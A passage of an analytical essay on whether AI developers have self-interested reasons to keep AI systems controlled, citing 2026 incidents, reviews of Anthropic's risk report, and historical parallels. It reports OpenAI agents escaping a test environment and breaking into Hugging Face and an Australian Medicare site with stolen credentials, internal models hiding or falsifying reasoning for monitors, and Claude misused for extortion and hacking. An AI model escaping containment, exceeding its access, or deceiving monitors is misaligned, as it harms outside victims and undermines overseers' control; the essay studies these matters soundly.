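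A system that obeys its user is not necessarily safe, either. OpenAI first trained GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, to be as helpful as possible, and then to refuse harmful requests. A tester quoted by Guest and colleagues found that the early version tried to fulfil any request, however vicious. A developer who wanted help with crimes could have stopped after the first round of training and had a system that suited that purpose.

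Partial progress on safety can also increase the danger, by making developers willing to release systems that are still too risky for society. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley. Suppose a developer would gain 10 units from releasing a system and lose 100 in a disaster, while society as a whole would gain 50 and lose 10,000. The developer will release the system once the risk of disaster falls below 10% (10 ÷ 100), but society gains only if the risk is below 0.5% (50 ÷ 10,000).

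| Risk of disaster if released | Does the developer release it? | Does society gain from release? |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | No | No |
| 8% | Yes | No |
| 0.1% | Yes | Yes |

Safety work that cuts the risk from 15% to 8% leaves society worse off if the developer then releases a system it would otherwise have withheld, as it does here. A developer with a commercial motive for control could easily stop at this point, because the system is controlled well enough to be worth selling and everyone else bears most of the remaining risk.

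### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to look for information they needed for a task. A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website, but the company had not yet noticed.

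Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes this earlier incident, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the Australian government gave to parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a site that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the site's internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or other personal information.

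Neither incident was a full loss of control, but both show that an AI system can be very useful even when it is poorly controlled. Someone who asks for figures on medical spending and receives them has no complaint about the product. The agent's persistence would make it valuable to a customer, but it also led the agent to attack the website, harming someone who was not a customer.

The Medicare agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Developers sometimes have a good reason to test a model without safeguards, because they need to know what it can do. Even so, the missing safeguards are what one would expect if a company controlled its systems mainly to make its products acceptable. It would protect its customers from the version it sells and take less care with the version it uses itself, although both can reach other people's computers.

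The break-in did little harm to Australia and some harm to OpenAI. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, publicly criticised the company, and the incident strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI therefore had a self-interested reason to prevent such break-ins, but only because Australia learned who was responsible. The agency that runs Medicare apparently learned of the break-in from OpenAI. A secretive developer could have said nothing and probably avoided these consequences.

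### Eighty-three days of silence

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare site | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its site | 88 |
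| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

For up to 54 days, OpenAI did not know that its agent had broken into a government system. It found out because the Hugging Face incident led it to review billions of earlier test and training runs. As at Los Alamos, an accident prompted a search that the organisation could have made sooner. The scale of the review supports the view that developers respond when a failure embarrasses them, but OpenAI had not been watching closely enough to notice the government break-in before the Hugging Face incident.

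OpenAI then waited at least 29 days to tell the victim. The company says it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but now accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email*, 2026). Meanwhile, the agency did not know that its site had a weakness, which a criminal could also have found. Prime Minister Albanese said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

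The Australian government was also slow. OpenAI had sent its warning to an address for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day, and it took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles did not yet know about the incident, and he says Altman did not mention it. Altman may not have known about it either.

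### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

A developer may also not know what its models might do in future. *Risk Report* (2026), published in August by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals, but lists ways this could be wrong. The models might have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. These are the faults ordinary customers would be least likely to report.

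Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

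If they are right, Anthropic was safe because its models had limited ability. Aum Shinrikyo's biological work was fairly safe for much the same reason, although Anthropic is far more careful and competent. Limited ability is a poor long-term safeguard for Anthropic because its business is to make its models more capable.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists several lapses that the company's report discusses. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training. Monitors read this reasoning to catch bad intentions, so a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning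 that will pass monitoring.

Anthropic deserves some credit for outsiders knowing this. It had the right to veto the October review or remove any part of it, and did neither. It had less to gain from publishing a harsh review than from blocking it, unless it expected to win trust by being open. But Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the company's internal report, so they could not independently look for problems that its staff had missed.

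METR had much greater access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold gives a developer time to prepare only if the developer notices when its models have crossed it.

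Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was withholding details that could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR describes as open to several interpretations.

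Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the danger from AI agents working inside their companies. No law required them to accept an outside evaluator, and the Soviet nuclear industry did nothing comparable before Chernobyl. But the arrangement depends on the companies' consent, and developers with the most to hide have little reason to volunteer.

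### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said the reason he was given concerned his communication with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

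According to Chan, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher might break a confidentiality rule while trying to make an investigation more thorough. Outsiders have not seen what the researchers shared, so they cannot tell whether it would have helped a competitor or only embarrassed the company. The researchers have their reputations to defend, and OpenAI has reason to avoid appearing to punish dissent.

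The effect on safety culture depends on what the remaining employees believe. An engineer who thinks the three were dismissed for speaking too frankly to an evaluator will see frankness as riskier than before, even if OpenAI is telling the truth. The researchers warned of this in their letter. The company could reduce the effect by telling staff exactly what they may share with evaluators and by letting someone independent of management review similar dismissals in future.

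The three could at least publish their side of the story. No Iraqi scientist could have done this under Saddam Hussein, and outsiders would probably never learn of a similar dismissal in a secret military laboratory.

### Calls to slow down

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Polborn's model of a race leads to a similar conclusion. The change also shows that such a promise offers little assurance when the company that made it can withdraw it as the race gets closer.

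Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

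ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Amodei may still have been sincere, because a developer can want everyone to slow down but think it pointless to do so alone. But a company that only wanted to look responsible could have said and done the same things. Such a company would try to weaken a binding limit on speed, whereas a sincere one would accept it.

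The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not include such a limit. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties. Audits could still find faults that a company had missed, and a company that disliked the results would risk embarrassment.

### Models that stay inside the company

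*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. These sources said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders want to stop training new models, while others think researchers can solve the problem.

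These sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing than others to speak to a reporter. But the companies' replies make the account more believable. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

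Decisions to keep a company's strongest model off the market or to delay training are some of the best evidence so far that AI developers will make sacrifices for control. Withholding the model gives up revenue, and delaying training gives rivals time to catch up. Better security also protects the company from theft, a danger that leaders of weapons programmes addressed more quickly than most others.

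A company gives up less by withholding a model from release if it can still use the model itself. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. A model that can do this is also valuable for developing the next one. Unreleased models can still harm people outside the company. They were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

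When a company uses a model internally, on its own code and computers, it is exposed to the model's faults, so self-interest should make it want to control the model. But several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that the executives would put profit first. If the employees are right, the executives do not fully understand the danger they are exposed to.

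### China's reasons to keep AI under control

American leaders often justify developing AI quickly by pointing to China. President Donald Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a project like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could start a race with China by acting as though one were already under way.

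Chinese officials and companies have made public statements about control. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a vehicle that nobody can safely speed up without reliable brakes. A national safety framework published in September 2025 lists the loss of human control as a risk. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a framework that sets red lines for dangerous abilities and warning levels that come before them.

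These documents show that Chinese developers know about the danger. It is harder to judge whether they act on it, since writing a framework is much easier than delaying a profitable model. Secrecy about test results would not prove carelessness, because outsiders cannot distinguish a company that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing from one that does not test.

China's rules on political speech are better evidence of what its government will sacrifice for control over AI. Since August 2023, they have barred public AI services from generating content that incites people to subvert state power, and companies have had to spend money and accept less useful chatbots to comply. The Communist Party has a large stake of its own in this form of control. Soviet leaders similarly kept warheads away from their own generals, even though this made the country less ready for war. Controlling what a chatbot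 says about a country's leaders does not necessarily make the underlying model safe, but it has given the Chinese government some of the power and expertise to regulate developers.

Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of journal articles by Chinese military writers for a 2024 study and found many doubts about whether AI systems would be trustworthy enough in war. This fits the argument from usefulness, since officers do not want a weapon that fails or fires on their own side. But they have less reason to worry about a system that works perfectly for years and then fails once on a scale that no exercise could reveal.

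### Military programmes and their rivals

Rival states can agree on control when both would suffer from losing it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes how the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement supports the self-interest argument in a case where the danger to both leaders is obvious. But it covers only one use of AI, and it probably required little of either leader, because neither was known to be planning to give that decision to a machine.

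Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could also work together on shared safety procedures and on ways to verify what an AI system is doing. Other safety research is riskier to share because it may make a rival's systems more capable or reveal military secrets.

A state can also give up control out of fear. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching a nuclear counter-attack if a first strike killed the leadership, as a precedent for automating such decisions. They think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. By most accounts, the Soviet system left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker, so the leaders did not completely trust a machine. But like Saddam Hussein's orders in 1991, it made retaliation more certain and also raised the risk of a mistake.

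*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that rival states can also restrain an AI project. A state that loses control of a powerful AI endangers every other state, and one that keeps control may dominate them. Either way, the others have a reason to sabotage the project, by hacking it or even attacking its data centres. A government that expects this might hold back. But it might also hide the project, move it underground and tell fewer people about it, as Iraq did with its nuclear work after Israel bombed its reactor. That secrecy would make the project's safety problems harder to find.

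Public statements reveal little about what armed forces do in practice. Russia's votes against United Nations resolutions on autonomous weapons, for example, are evidence of its attitude to outside rules, not of how carefully its engineers test such weapons. Armed forces generally keep their weapons' faults secret from their enemies, which also hides them from anyone trying to compare safety records.

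### xAI and criminal users

Musk has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, but he founded xAI in 2023 to compete with the leading developers. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. The company apologised, removed posts and blamed a change to the system's instructions. The day after the posts appeared, it released a more powerful model, Grok 4, without the detailed safety report that its main competitors usually publish. It published one in August.

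Less than a week after Grok's offensive posts, the US defence department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, and similar contracts with its competitors. Officials had presumably negotiated it before the incident. Even so, xAI kept one of its most important customers after an obvious and humiliating failure to control its system. Customers put up with faults when they want a product enough, which limits how far market pressure can be expected to make developers control their systems.

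Criminals and spies can use AI systems that the companies that trained them have already done most of the work to make controllable. Guest and colleagues use the term "bad principal" problem for cases where a system is aligned with someone who wants to misuse it. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November it said that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had succeeded in a few cases. China denied any involvement.

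Claude sometimes told these hackers that it had found secrets when the information was already public. They had to check its results, which gave them a selfish reason to want a more reliable system. But fixing these errors would have helped them attack more people, and their self-interest gave them no reason to prevent harm to their targets.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

Two outbreaks of hostile software in 2017 show that its makers may take little care over where it spreads. Both programs were worms, which copy themselves between computers without anyone's help. They had no intelligence or goals, so they are a simpler test of their makers' care than an AI system would be.

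WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017 and demanded payment to release them. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. WannaCry's makers apparently wanted money but collected less than $150,000 in the first few months, partly because victims learned that paying did not reliably restore their files. A British security researcher stopped most of the outbreak within a day, after finding an off switch in the software almost by accident.

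If the makers were after money, they had a selfish reason to build a more controllable worm. Victims would have paid more readily if payment had worked, and a smaller outbreak would have attracted less attention from governments. Haste or incompetence may explain their failure to control it better than indifference does. Some analysts suspected that the worm escaped before its makers had finished it, but nobody outside the group can confirm this.

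NotPetya appeared that June and entered many companies through Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like another attempt at extortion, but it destroyed data whether or not the victim paid. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, which was already in conflict with Ukraine, and Russia denied responsibility. The worm spread far beyond Ukraine and crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk. It also reached Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company. The American government estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

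The attackers may have expected some of this spread and not cared, or they may have released a weapon they did not understand. Either way, Russia suffered little damage compared with others, and Rosneft said it had kept producing oil by switching to a backup system. A hostile state that loses so little when its weapon spreads has little selfish reason to contain it.

The Stuxnet worm is the best counterexample. It damaged machines that Iran used to enrich uranium, and journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted making it. It also infected tens of thousands of other computers but did them little harm, because its makers had designed it to attack only particular equipment and to stop spreading after a set date. They probably did this partly to keep the operation secret, since a worm that damaged every computer it reached would have been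 discovered much sooner. But it spread further than they seem to have intended, and a small security company in Belarus found it in 2010.
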